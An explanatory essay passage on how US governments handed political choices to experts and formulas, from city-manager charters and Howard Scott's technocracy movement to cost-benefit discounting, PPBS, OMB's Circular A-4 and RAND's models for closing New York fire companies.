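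Effects on individual residents also appear to have been small. Carreri and colleagues estimate that reform lowered black residents' earnings by about 1.5 percent and made no clear difference to immigrants' earnings. They inferred earnings from people's occupations, ages and regions, so they would miss a pay cut for someone who stayed in the same job. *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform* reports no fall in the share of city jobs held by foreign-born white people from 1850 to 1940, although historians had expected immigrants to lose such jobs when merit rules replaced patronage. Irish immigrants gained jobs, mostly manual ones in small and medium-sized cities.

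Manager government spread again after the Second World War, possibly for racial reasons rather than for efficiency. Grumbach and colleagues find that northern cities were more likely to adopt it if more black Americans moved there from the South between 1940 and 1970. Migrants choose cities for reasons that might also affect city government, so the researchers used a statistical method that isolates the part of the migration that did not depend on conditions in the city. This makes it more likely that migration caused the switch, but it doesn't prove why. For example, a growing city might adopt manager government because it has more services to run.

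Black residents had little doubt about the motive. At a 1940 meeting in Atlantic City, a black speaker asked the plan's main advocate how much authority the manager would have. She replied that "the colored man" must now "forget self and race" and work for the whole community.

### Giving voters a veto

The same period also produced a movement in the opposite direction, which introduced three ways for public argument to change a decision directly. Many states and many new city charters adopted the initiative, which lets citizens propose a law by petition and then vote on it, and the referendum, which lets them approve or reject a law that their representatives have passed. Some charters added the recall, a vote to remove an official before his term ends.

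Businessmen who had backed Galveston's commission opposed these measures. One complained that the city had too many black dockworkers, unskilled white labourers and barrooms to let voters ratify its laws. Elsewhere, Hays argues, reformers often added the measures to win over people who disliked the rest of the charter, then made them hard to use. Some charters required signatures from 25 or 30 per cent of voters.

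Clinton Woodruff of the National Municipal League, the reformers' main national organisation, thought the value of these powers "lies in their existence rather than in their use". Weber later made a similar point about parliamentary inquiries. But officials have no reason to worry about a petition that nobody could realistically complete. However, Hajnal and Lewis report that local use of these powers has grown rapidly in recent decades, and they found higher turnout in California cities where voters used them.

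### Howard Scott and the price system

City managers worked for an elected council, but Howard Scott wanted to do away with the council too. He had few scientific credentials and got angry when asked about his past, but he was a very good talker. In 1919 he helped found the Technical Alliance, a research group that included the economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen believed that businessmen cared too much about profit to run industry well and that engineers should replace them. The group broke up in 1921 because few people wanted a new economic system during a boom, according to *Technocracy 2.0*, a Brooklyn Rail essay that compares the movement with today's technology executives.

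The Depression brought the idea back. In 1932 Scott and Walter Rautenstrauch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, formed the Committee on Technocracy. They asked why people were going without when the country had the factories to supply them, and Scott blamed the price system. In his followers' scheme, engineers would measure all the energy that North America used in a given period. They would set aside what industry needed to build and maintain its plant, then divide the rest equally among the population as certificates. Each product would cost as much energy as it took to make. The certificates would carry their owners' names and expire, so that nobody could trade or save them. Shops would cancel each certificate when it was spent, and engineers would use the records to track what people were buying. Boards of experts would run the industries, and there would be no parties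 or elected officials.

Energy is easier to measure than human welfare, but it leaves out a great deal. An hour with a surgeon takes little energy, so it would be cheap however few surgeons there were. The engineers would also have to decide how much energy to reserve for new factories, and therefore how much people should give up now to have more later. Parliaments regularly argue about that trade-off, and measuring energy can't settle it.

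For a while, this hardly mattered. The New York Times began reporting on the committee in the summer of 1932, and by August hundreds of letters were arriving from universities, unions and civic leaders. Scott dined with bankers and newspaper editors. Then reporters looked into his qualifications, and in January 1933 the committee split. The same month he answered his critics in a radio address from the Hotel Pierre in New York, before about 400 bankers, economists, artists and others. He said that time would tell. A year later, a writer recalled the speech as "a jumble of unfinished and half-baked sentences".

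### Why did it collapse?

Many accounts blame the speech, and it probably does explain why the press turned so quickly from admiration to ridicule, although the split and the questions about Scott's credentials had already done some damage. The movement survived, and Scott's new organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, held large rallies in the late 1930s. Its members wore grey and drove grey cars. The Brooklyn Rail credits it with hundreds of thousands of members, though that figure may come partly from the movement's own publicity.

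Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which gave people a less drastic response to the Depression, may well have kept the technocracy craze from coming back. Some historians credit it with ending the craze, but it can't have, because the craze was over by the end of January 1933 and Roosevelt did not take office until March.

The historian William Akin rejected the New Deal explanation and argued that the technocrats never had a workable theory of how to establish their system. His explanation fits the long decline better than the other two. Technocracy Incorporated stayed out of party politics and waited for the price system to fail so that it could step in. It predicted the collapse for 1937, and later for some time before 1940. When neither prediction came true, its members had little to do except wait, and after 1948 their numbers fell steadily.

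Few engineers or scientists ever joined the technocrats, who wanted to put technical experts in power, and the American Engineering Council accused the movement of using questionable data. Artists and science fiction writers were more enthusiastic. Burnham would soon predict that managers and technicians were about to become a ruling class, although the technicians had just rejected that role.

Critics at the time also thought that Americans could benefit from technology without giving up democracy. Most voters may have agreed, but nobody ever asked them.

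### Why the smaller change lasted

City reformers could change one charter at a time, and a city that disliked its manager plan could go back to a mayor, as Cleveland did in 1931. Scott's plan required a whole continent to give up money, parties and private industry together, so it could not be tried first in a single city such as Dayton.

The reformers also had stronger support from business. Chambers of commerce campaigned for new charters in city after city, and Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller helped fund a research bureau in New York that pressed for reform from outside the government. Scott proposed to put such people out of business. Their support for the reformers may explain the different outcomes just as well as the modesty of the charters does, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

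The commission plan was about as modest as the manager plan and had the same supporters, but it still fell out of favour. In eleven states, 43 per cent of the new charters of the 1910s set up commissions and 35 per cent set up managers. In the 1920s, 6 per cent set up commissions and 71 per cent set up managers. Cities found that when five commissioners each ran a department, nobody was in charge of the whole administration, and that appointing a manager solved this problem.

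Hays quotes an investigator from the 1930s who found that people in the poorer wards objected less to the manager's policies than to having nobody of their own economic level on the council. A city can give these residents representation and still have a professional administrator. Portland, Oregon, recently replaced four citywide council seats with twelve elected from districts, Harvard's Ash Center reports, and the same charter reform gave the city a professional administrator.

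## How did cost-benefit analysis and program budgeting turn political choices into calculations?

The engineers who gained real influence over federal spending in the 1930s belonged to the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's levees, dams and harbours. They measured in dollars and took their instructions from Congress, whereas Howard Scott wanted engineers to measure the economy in energy and do without a legislature. The Corps used cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a money value on a project's good and bad effects and compare the two totals.

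### Dams that had to pay for themselves

The Army Corps of Engineers began standardising its routine calculations in the 1920s, according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). Such calculations offered Congress a possible way to curb vote-trading, in which members supported dams in each other's districts to get dams in their own, much as ward councillors had traded sewers for streets. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress declared that the federal government should help to control floods if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs".

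The words "to whomsoever" settled in advance the political question of whether it mattered who benefited. Suppose a levee costs $8 million to build, does $1 million of damage to tenant farmers' land downstream, and adds $10 million to the value of a few large estates. The levee passes the test because its benefits exceed its costs by $1 million. Nobody has to compensate the tenants, and the total doesn't show that they lost anything.

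Planners also had to price things that nobody sells. They could compare house prices in clean and polluted areas, ask people in surveys what they would pay, or borrow a figure from a study done elsewhere. In an example from the National Research Council, a study finds that anglers in Texas would pay $25 for a day's fishing, and planners multiply that by the number of fishing days a project would destroy in Louisiana. This assumes that people in both states value fishing equally. For general recreation, the Corps had its own scale, which ran from $2.90 to $8.69 a day in 2002. Analysts scored each site's quality to decide where it belonged on the scale.

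In 2004 the Corps still had to apply the 1936 test as a strict rule when it recommended projects to Congress. The Council thought this was bad practice, because the estimates are uncertain, some losses have no sensible price, and a total can't show who gains and who loses. The Council cited a 1996 essay in which Kenneth Arrow and ten other prominent economists recommended a cost-benefit analysis of every major regulation but did not want the result to bind agency heads. Under their proposal, an official who went ahead when the costs far exceeded the benefits would have to explain why.

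Under that arrangement, an official still has to make a decision and defend it in public. The Corps's engineers have less freedom, but Congress wrote the test, can rewrite it, and still votes on the projects. This is delegation, although supporters of a dam that fails the test have to persuade members of Congress without the Corps's recommendation.

### Calculation as a defence

In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argues that the Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit accounting reluctantly, because it was on the defensive and not because its engineers were confidently extending their methods into politics. The engineers had firm ideas about which rivers suited dams and which farmers would welcome them, and they had always settled plans through political negotiation.

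Early in the century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures because they came from the Corps. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, dates the change to about 1940, when utility companies and railroads began to attack the numbers. Federal dams competed with the utilities to sell electricity, and canals competed with the railroads for freight. The Corps also had a rival in government, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the West and calculated their benefits differently.

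The engineers replied that they made their choices by calculation alone. Their opponents then held them to this claim at hearings and in lawsuits, where an engineer who had counted a benefit for one river had to explain why he had left it out for another. The Corps needed written rules to answer such questions, and once it had them it could not easily go back to judgement. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, adds that engineers were practising this kind of analysis before economists joined in.

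If Porter is right, strict numerical rules can be a sign that experts are weak. A surgeon whose patients trust her doesn't have to publish a formula for deciding when to operate. Comparisons between countries partly support him. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a critical account by a British campaign group, says that elected politicians and other agencies could challenge American engineers more easily than their French or British counterparts. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, contrasts open, quantitative and adversarial regulation in the United States with Britain's closed, informal style. The reviewer partly blames the British style for the "mad cow" epidemic, during which complacent officials had not even set up a database of affected herds.

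The timing also fits the claim, if the claim is about strict rules rather than numbers in general. The Corps was already calculating benefits in the 1920s, and Congress imposed its test four years before the worst of the attacks. The attacks explain only why the engineers' rough estimates became a detailed common method.

But the British motorway objectors also had a published method to examine, and it didn't help them much because they couldn't cross-examine officials about it. American opponents could use the Corps's numbers against a dam because they could argue their case in hearings and courts. They also tended to be railroads and power companies, which could afford their own experts, while a tenant farmer had the same right to check the arithmetic but was much less likely to be able to use it.

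Strict numbers do not necessarily end an argument either. People in the Chehalis Basin of Washington State have fought about flood control for over a century. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that cost-benefit analysis had failed to calm the dispute and had even contributed to the deadlock. They consider the case typical.

### What is a benefit in fifty years worth?

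Most of a dam's costs come early and its benefits arrive over decades, so analysts need to compare dollars at different dates. They do this by discounting, with the formula

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is a benefit received in t years, r is the yearly discount rate, and PV is the benefit's present value. At a rate of 3 per cent, $100 invested today becomes $103 in a year, so analysts treat $103 a year from now as worth $100 now.

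The discount rate has little effect over one year, but over fifty it can determine the result of the analysis. Suppose a sea wall would cost $300 million today and prevent $1 billion of flood damage in fifty years.

| Discount rate | (1 + r)^50 | Present value of $1 billion | Does the wall pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.69 | $372 million | Yes |
| 3% | 4.38 | $228 million | No |
| 7% | 29.46 | $34 million | No |

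The wall passes the cost-benefit test at any discount rate below about 2.4 per cent. Even if engineers agreed on every detail of the storm, the wall and the damage, the decision would still depend on the discount rate, which is unrelated to any of them.

There is a serious argument for a high discount rate, but it depends on somebody investing the $300 million instead of building the wall, and leaving it alone for fifty years. At 7 per cent, the money would grow to about $8.8 billion, enough to repair the flood damage eight times over, so people in the future would be better off without the wall. But a government that rejects a sea wall is more likely to cut taxes or spend the money on something else, leaving the people whose houses flood with no fund to pay for repairs.

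Many economists build the rate up from its parts instead, using a formula that comes from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

In this formula, g is the rate at which people get richer, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. The remaining term, δ, is how much less a person's welfare counts each year simply because it comes later. If g is 2 per cent, η is 1 and δ is zero, the discount rate is 2 per cent and the government builds the wall. Raising δ to 1 per cent makes the discount rate 3 per cent, and the government doesn't build it.

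Economists can estimate growth, though not very well fifty years ahead, and they can observe how impatient people are about their own money. But someone who would rather have a holiday now than a better one later is making a choice about his own life, which doesn't justify discounting a stranger's. Whether a child born in 2070 matters as much as one alive today is a question about what people owe each other, and citizens can argue about it without knowing economics.

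The effect is even clearer with lives. If analysts give every life the same money value and discount it like any other benefit, preventing 100 deaths fifty years from now counts as much as preventing 37 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, or about three at 7 per cent.

### A budget for the whole government

The Corps compared each project's benefits with its costs, but in the 1960s federal officials tried to compare nearly everything the government did. An ordinary budget lists what each agency will spend on items such as salaries, fuel and buildings. Under the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), officials grouped spending by purpose to see which activities served the same aim and which did so most cheaply.

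Program budgeting started at the Pentagon in 1961, under the defence secretary Robert McNamara. GAO's *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 history by Congress's auditors, explains that each armed service had previously prepared its own budget, often duplicating the others and looking only one year ahead. Under the new system, planners reviewed what the military needed, drew up five-year programs to meet those needs, and used the first year as the annual budget request. The air force's bombers and the navy's missile submarines could destroy the same target, for example, so McNamara's analysts could put them under one heading and compare them.

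McNamara was an outsider who used calculation against the generals and admirals, while the Corps engineers Porter describes used it to protect themselves from outsiders. It gave McNamara a way around the problem Weber had described, of a minister who is an amateur among professionals, and at least as much power as it gave his analysts.

President Lyndon Johnson announced on 25 August 1965 that he would extend the system to the rest of the government. He hoped to control federal programs instead of "having them control us". The Bureau of the Budget required 22 departments and agencies to take part and encouraged 17 more. They had ten days to name someone to run the system, and had to produce a final program structure less than four months after the formal instructions.

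Each agency had to describe its work as a hierarchy of purposes. In GAO's example, the hierarchy runs from education to secondary education, to college preparation, to teachers and books. The agency then wrote a multi-year plan with targets, a memorandum comparing ways to meet them, and special studies of difficult questions.

Many agencies could not do it. Officials who ran Upward Bound, a program to improve the skills and motivation of poor high school students, could not separate its effects from everything else that happened to the students. In November 1966 Johnson complained that too many agencies had been slow and that the system was not shaping top management's decisions. The government created almost 900 new posts and sent over 4,500 staff on courses. In 1971 it dropped the system in civilian agencies, with what GAO calls "remarkably little comment".

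### Why the civilian version failed

The political scientist Allen Schick argued in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that PPBS never became part of the routines officials used to put a budget together. Agencies prepared their program plans separately from their budget requests. Congress kept voting money under the old headings, so staff had to translate every program into them. Havens, who worked in the budget bureau at the time, confirmed this in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977). He recalled that PPBS enthusiasts often shut out the people who prepared the real budget, hinting that they "should stick to counting beans".

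Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, thought better organisation would not have saved program budgeting. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969) he argued that nobody knew how to do it, because nobody could say how to arrange a whole government's aims and work out what each program contributed to them. He favoured analysis, and complained that officials were wasting their few good analysts on filling in forms.

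Both explanations are partly true, but Wildavsky's is more fundamental. A longer timetable would have given agencies better data and might have eased the shortage of trained people, which Novick (1971), in *Program Analysis Revisited*, considered the biggest single obstacle. But agencies still would not have known how many hospital beds are worth one school. Some agencies objected at the time that the choice between health and education was political and that analysis could not replace it. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs*, concluded that the system's backers had a naive idea of politics and that it failed for precisely the reasons its early critics had given.

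The Pentagon was better placed on both counts. It had several hundred analysts and a system that had been in development for ten years, largely at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force. It also had one secretary who wanted analysis and could overrule the services. Two ways of hitting a target are also easier to compare than a weapon and a school, because they have the same aim. The department was still using PPBS when GAO wrote in 1997, and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the system that succeeded it.

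Havens says that very few people meant PPBS to replace political choice, and he found the idea of Lyndon Johnson letting technicians and computers limit his freedom of action "mind-boggling". Havens had helped to run the system and was defending its reputation, but the record mostly supports him, since Johnson continued to make the decisions. Members of Congress had a stronger complaint, which was that they could not get the PPBS documents and so were at a disadvantage in arguing about the president's proposals. If the system had worked, it would have strengthened the White House against Congress.

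The end of PPBS fits poorly with the weak inevitability thesis, which holds that decisions drift to experts unless people resist. Some members of Congress objected, but their opposition was minor compared with the system's own difficulties. The civilian version failed mostly because it was laborious and produced little that anyone used. The analysis outlasted the procedure. Havens reports that budget officials kept asking for costs, benefits and alternatives as part of their normal work, and that Congress adopted similar ideas in 1974, in the same act that created its own budget office. Agencies also kept their analysis units. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, notes that the units' founders expected them to sit at the top of an organisation and advise its most senior people.

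### Regulations on the scales

Regulations cost the government little but can cost businesses and consumers a great deal, so the government's budget leaves out most of their cost. The Bureau of the Budget became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1970, and a year later the White House began using it to supervise regulators. OMB (1971) required agencies to submit their environmental, consumer and safety rules before issuing them. Consumer advocates objected that OMB could now block a proposal before the public heard of it.

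In 1981 President Ronald Reagan made cost-benefit analysis the standard for this review. He ordered agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to issue a major regulation unless its benefits to society outweighed its costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, checked their work. In 1993 President Bill Clinton replaced the order with a milder one, which required benefits to "justify" costs and let agencies consider fairness and unmeasured effects.

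Presidents can't impose either test where Congress has ruled it out. In 2001 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, because the Clean Air Act requires it to protect public health. Congress made that choice in 1970 and had not reversed it, despite thirty years of economists' advice.

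Circular A-4 contains OMB's instructions for the analysis. From 2003, OMB had agencies calculate results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, and let them add a lower rate for effects on future generations. After taking public comments, President Joe Biden's administration issued a new version in November 2023. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists the main changes: a discount rate of 2 per cent, guidance on who gains and loses, and conditions under which agencies could count effects abroad. Agencies could also give more weight to a dollar that went to a poorer person. This reopened the question of whether it matters who benefits, which Congress had settled in 1936 with the phrase "to whomsoever".

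The sea wall would have passed under this version, but at the end of January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 circular. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the change to February, less than a year after agencies began applying the new rules to their proposals. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal programs.

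Both sides claimed to be correcting the analysis. EDGI, a group that campaigns for access to environmental data, says in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that economists and philosophers widely support a 2 per cent rate and that this rate favours policies protecting future generations. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* quotes Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, who called revoking the 2023 circular "the right thing to do". The technical reasons for preferring one rate to another, such as long-run changes in interest rates, had changed little between November 2023 and January 2025, but a different president had taken office.

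Trump's order also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issued a new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules below zero. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains how to calculate that total, using a discount rate of 7 per cent. OIRA's staff argue that the rate doesn't favour either side, because savings from one rule may come before or after the costs of another. That is fair, but the calculation leaves out benefits. A rule that cost firms $10 million and prevented illness worth $100 million would count as a $10 million cost. The method is therefore not cost-benefit analysis, and the president made the most important choice, which was what to leave out.

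### Did the numbers narrow the debate?

In *Thinking like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman argues that cost-benefit analysis and program budgeting did turn political choices into calculations. She describes an "economic style of reasoning" that spread through Washington between the 1960s and the 1980s. People who use it ask whether a policy is efficient, what incentives it creates and whether a market could do the job. Berman identifies a main route for its spread in the analysts from RAND and the program budgeting system, PPBS, who went on to staff the new policy offices and teach in public policy schools.

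In Berman's account, this style made other kinds of argument look unserious. In 1970 a senator could say that people had a right to clean air and that polluters were doing wrong. A decade or two later, someone who wanted influence over the same policy needed to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Claims about rights, equality or corporate power became harder to make because they were discredited. Everyone kept the right to talk about justice, but fewer officials thought it answered their question. She also thinks the style constrained Democrats more than Republicans. Reagan's officials used it only when it helped them, while Democrats, who had done much to introduce it, tended to accept its conclusions.

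It is hard to tell how much of the change economists caused. During the same years inflation rose, unions lost members and conservatives won elections, and any of these could have made politicians less interested in equality. Berman's evidence is stronger on how officials in particular offices came to reason than on what they would have decided otherwise. The air quality standards also show that a moral commitment can survive if Congress writes it into law.

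Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that political argument without numbers often favours the best connected. A senator who wants a useless dam in his state, for example, would rather talk about regional pride than publish an estimate. OMB (2023) maintained that analysis helps the public and other branches of government understand what a decision will do. Requiring analysis can also obstruct officials who want to abolish rules, because they too have to show their figures. Even the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of OIRA, has suggested that OIRA's review was a formidable barrier to reckless deregulation.

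Leaded petrol is the best-known example in the defenders' favour. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead, which would have helped small refineries. EPA's analysts then estimated that the benefits of removing the lead, mostly to health, were many times the cost, and in 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90 per cent. It is hard to think of a clearer case of officials using published estimates to overcome favouritism, since the children with lead in their blood had no lobbyists to match the refineries'.

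In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005), Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argue that a cost-benefit test would probably have rejected EPA's first order to refineries to reduce lead in gasoline, in 1973, because nobody could yet put reliable figures on the harm. EPA issued that order under a law that let it act to protect health without proving that the benefits exceeded the costs. Some of the best evidence in 1985 came from blood samples taken in the late 1970s, which showed lead levels falling as refineries used less lead.

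## What happened when a computer model helped decide which fire stations to close?

RAND had developed much of the Pentagon's program budgeting, and in January 1968 it began working for New York City. The fire department was one of its first clients there. Over the next decade the city used RAND's formulas to choose fire companies to close, many of them in poor neighbourhoods where fires were destroying people's homes. (A fire company is a crew with its own vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck. One firehouse may hold several companies.)

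### Why the city hired RAND

John Lindsay became mayor of New York in 1966 after promising to reform the city's government. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, thought that crime, drug use and fire alarms were growing at an "appalling" rate, and he wanted a research institute to study them. He failed to get money for one from the Ford Foundation, so he turned to RAND, which was looking for work outside the military. He and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute.

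*Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the fire project, which Kolesar worked on. Between 1963 and 1968, alarms rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the department's resources hardly changed. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour.

At first everyone wanted a new communications system, since the department still used telegraph bells from the days of horse-drawn engines. The researchers came to think that where the companies were and how many went to each alarm mattered more. They rode to fires, slept in firehouses, and spent months cleaning up five years of computer records that nobody had analysed. They then built a simulation of the department, because testing new arrangements on real fires would have been dangerous.

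The fire chief, John O'Hagan, wanted many of the same changes and treated the researchers as allies. The researchers had few other allies. Some city officials thought they were the mayor's spies, and the city's comptroller, Abraham Beame, said that local professors could do anything useful more cheaply. The police department also had able analysts but no chief who wanted their results, and it stopped paying for RAND's work after the first year. The institute's president told a City Council hearing that his staff were telling the police things they didn't want to hear.

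### The square-root rule

Kolesar spent days in a room papered with maps of firehouses and fires, and began to wonder whether there was a simple law that said how many companies a district needed. The project's leader, Edward Blum, replied at once that distance falls with the square root of the number of companies. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked this against theory, simulations and measurements. The rule is

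D = k√(A/N)

Here D is the average distance a company travels to a fire, A is the area of the district, N is the number of available companies, and k is a constant that depends on things like the street layout. Each company covers an area of A/N, and the distance across an area grows with its square root. A city would therefore need four times as many companies to halve the average distance.

Suppose k is 0.6 and a district of 9 square miles has nine companies. The table shows what happens if the city closes one of them.

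| Companies available | Average distance before | Average distance after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (none busy) | 0.60 miles | 0.64 miles | 6% |
| 4 (five busy) | 0.90 miles | 1.04 miles | 15% |

The closure does far more harm on a busy evening than on a quiet morning, and a round-the-clock average can understate the harm at busy times. If five companies are busy for six hours a day and none are busy the rest of the time, the average distance rises by about 9 per cent. But the increase is 15 per cent during those six hours, when most of the district's fires may start.

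The modellers knew that busy companies mattered. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* sets out a formula that subtracts the average number of busy engines from the number stationed in a region. Analysts calculate that average by multiplying the alarm rate by the total engine time each alarm takes up. The formula could therefore account for a busy district if the figures entered were correct.

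Deciding what counted as a fair distribution was harder. The department divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven types by fire hazard, from valuable commercial property to small wooden houses. It then looked for regions with shorter average response times than similar regions, and closed companies there if neighbouring companies could cover for them.

Making response times more equal can increase the total time that people spend waiting for an engine, even though it sounds fair, because two regions of the same type can have very different numbers of fires. Imagine that one tenement district has 1,000 fires a year and an average response time of 3 minutes, while another has 100 fires and an average of 4 minutes. The department moves a company from the first to the second, and both end up at 3.4 minutes. The total wait rises from 3,400 minutes a year to 3,740.

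Choosing between equal response times and a shorter total wait is a political question, much like choosing a discount rate. Green and Kolesar report that another member of the team, Kenneth Rider, published a model in 1976 that let managers set the balance between the two. By then the city had closed fire companies in several rounds.

### The closings go to court

On 8 November 1972 the fire commissioner, Robert Lowery, announced that in two weeks the department would disband six engine companies and move seven other units. The city had 375 companies in total, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the RAND team's account. Residents and two firefighters, one of them the president of the firefighters' union, sued on 17 November. They argued that the city was denying people in poor minority neighbourhoods equal protection against fire. By Lowery's own figures,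 Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would together go from 72 engines to 67.

In *Maye v. Lindsay*, Judge Stewart (1972) heard the argument the day before the changes took effect and declined to stop them. He thought the residents had raised a substantial question about discrimination and wanted it tried quickly. But he found little data on what the thirteen changes would do, and accepted Lowery's sworn statement that a last-minute halt would "wreak havoc".

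By 1974 Beame was mayor and the city was in a severe budget crisis. His office asked for more closings, and O'Hagan, now fire commissioner, ordered eight companies closed on the morning of 14 December, seventeen days after he announced the plan. A judge heard the residents' case on 12 and 13 December. Their witnesses, none of them a demographer, were a former deputy fire chief, a fire lieutenant and a state assemblyman, who testified that seven of the eight areas were at least 90 per cent minority. The judge received census figures at 2 p.m. on the second day.

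In his ruling in *Towns v. Beame*, Cannella (1974) assumed for the sake of argument that the witnesses were right about the seven areas. The city then had to give a racially neutral reason for its choices, and it offered RAND's reports and O'Hagan's description of the model. Cannella accepted that the city had relied solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data" and considered the location of the closings a coincidence.

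The legal question was discrimination, and the judge thought the quality of city services was a matter for politicians, so he never had to decide whether the model was any good. Even a poor formula would have passed his test if the city had applied it honestly everywhere. The residents were in much the same position as the objectors to the Midlands motorways. RAND had described its methods in reports, but the residents had no forum where proving those methods wrong would have kept a firehouse open. Green and Kolesar say that the analysis behind the closings helped the city defeat the lawsuits.

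Firefighters had other ways to resist. In 1968 their unions used an arbitration over workload to make the city open 16 companies, mostly as second crews in overworked firehouses. Some firefighters who disliked RAND's experiments threw the researchers' stopwatches against the firehouse walls. The researchers found that the city kept as many companies on duty in the early morning as in the evening, when alarms peaked. They proposed several ways to match crews to the workload, and the union defeated every proposal.

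That victory may have made closings more likely. *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures* (Rider and Jacobs, 1975) found that wages made up over 95 per cent of the department's budget and that costs had risen mainly because of large pay increases. A mayor who needed to save money and could not change the shifts had few options besides employing fewer firefighters.

Counts of the closings differ. Green and Kolesar say that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Wolfe gives the fullest list in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation*, a rebuttal of a later book about the fires. Wolfe lists 28 companies disbanded between 1965 and 1977, but some of these were closer to name changes than closings, since the department sometimes disbanded one company to form another at the same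 address. By this count, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost only five. But a count that begins in 1965 includes the extra crews of 1968, most of which the department disbanded or moved in 1972 and 1974, while fires were still increasing.

### What burned the Bronx?

The journalist Joe Flood made the case widely known in *The Fires* (2010). Penguin Random House's description of the book claims that the fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the city's decision to withdraw fire protection on the basis of RAND's models. Flood's best-known figure is that one Bronx neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe checked the census for the tract he named and found 836 housing units, not buildings, in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. She knew O'Hagan personally and is defending his reputation, but anyone can check her figures against the census.

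The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and spent years attacking them, make a more serious criticism. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from their 1998 book, they object that RAND judged the department by how quickly its companies arrived and not by deaths, injuries or damage. RAND also measured arrival only at the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and took longest in crowded tenements.

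One of the modellers, Edward Ignall, had the same worry. In 1972 or 1973 he wrote to his colleagues asking what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed comparing the damage in past fires with the distance that engines had travelled. He also listed obstacles, such as that some fires burn for a long time before anybody reports them, so a quick response may come too late to help. These obstacles made the work difficult, but the city closed companies without an answer to his question. Ignall and two colleagues published their initial findings in 1978.

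The Wallaces also criticize RAND's data. Of the fifteen units whose journeys the researchers timed, eleven were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports that traffic and the time of day had only minor effects on speed, but it is hard to establish this for the Bronx from journeys in Manhattan. In defence of the travel-time formula, Green and Kolesar say that later tests in other cities supported it.

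Some of the Wallaces' other objections are weaker. They complain that a system designed around averages leaves about half the city with worse service than average, but almost any other system would too. They also say that RAND assumed two engines went to each alarm when the standard was three until late 1974. But Lowery told the court in 1972 that the department had cut the standard to two that August.

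Wolfe replies that officials made the decisions and RAND's staff were not present. She also notes that fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, even though the uniformed force shrank from over 14,300 to about 11,500 and fires peaked. This is evidence against the claim that the cuts caused a surge in deaths, but it is weaker evidence about housing losses, because a family can escape a fire and still lose their home.

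The closings can't have started the fires or the abandonment of buildings, as the simplest version of the critics' story claims, because both began earlier. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first closings that used RAND's model. The Wallaces themselves say that fires were already spreading from block to block by then, and that by 1969 landlords were abandoning buildings in the most crowded neighbourhoods. *Fires Next Time*, the sociologist Gregory Smithsimon's review of Flood's book in New Politics, describes an earlier cause, the refusal of banks and federal officials to support loans in non-white areas, which left owners without money for repairs. The closings could still have made the damage worse, since a fire that an earlier engine would have confined to one room may destroy the whole building if the engine arrives late.

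Estimates of how many fires were deliberate differ widely. Flood puts arson at under 7 per cent even in the late 1970s. A fire chief estimated in 1977 that investigators would have found 25 to 40 per cent of building fires to be deliberate if they had looked into every one.

It is also hard to say how much worse the closings made things. The most direct test would compare neighbourhoods that lost a fire company with similar ones that kept theirs, before and after each round of closings. Without that comparison, we can't use the Bronx's loss of about 300,000 residents during the 1970s to measure the effect of RAND's formulas, because landlords, banks and people moving to the suburbs all contributed to it.

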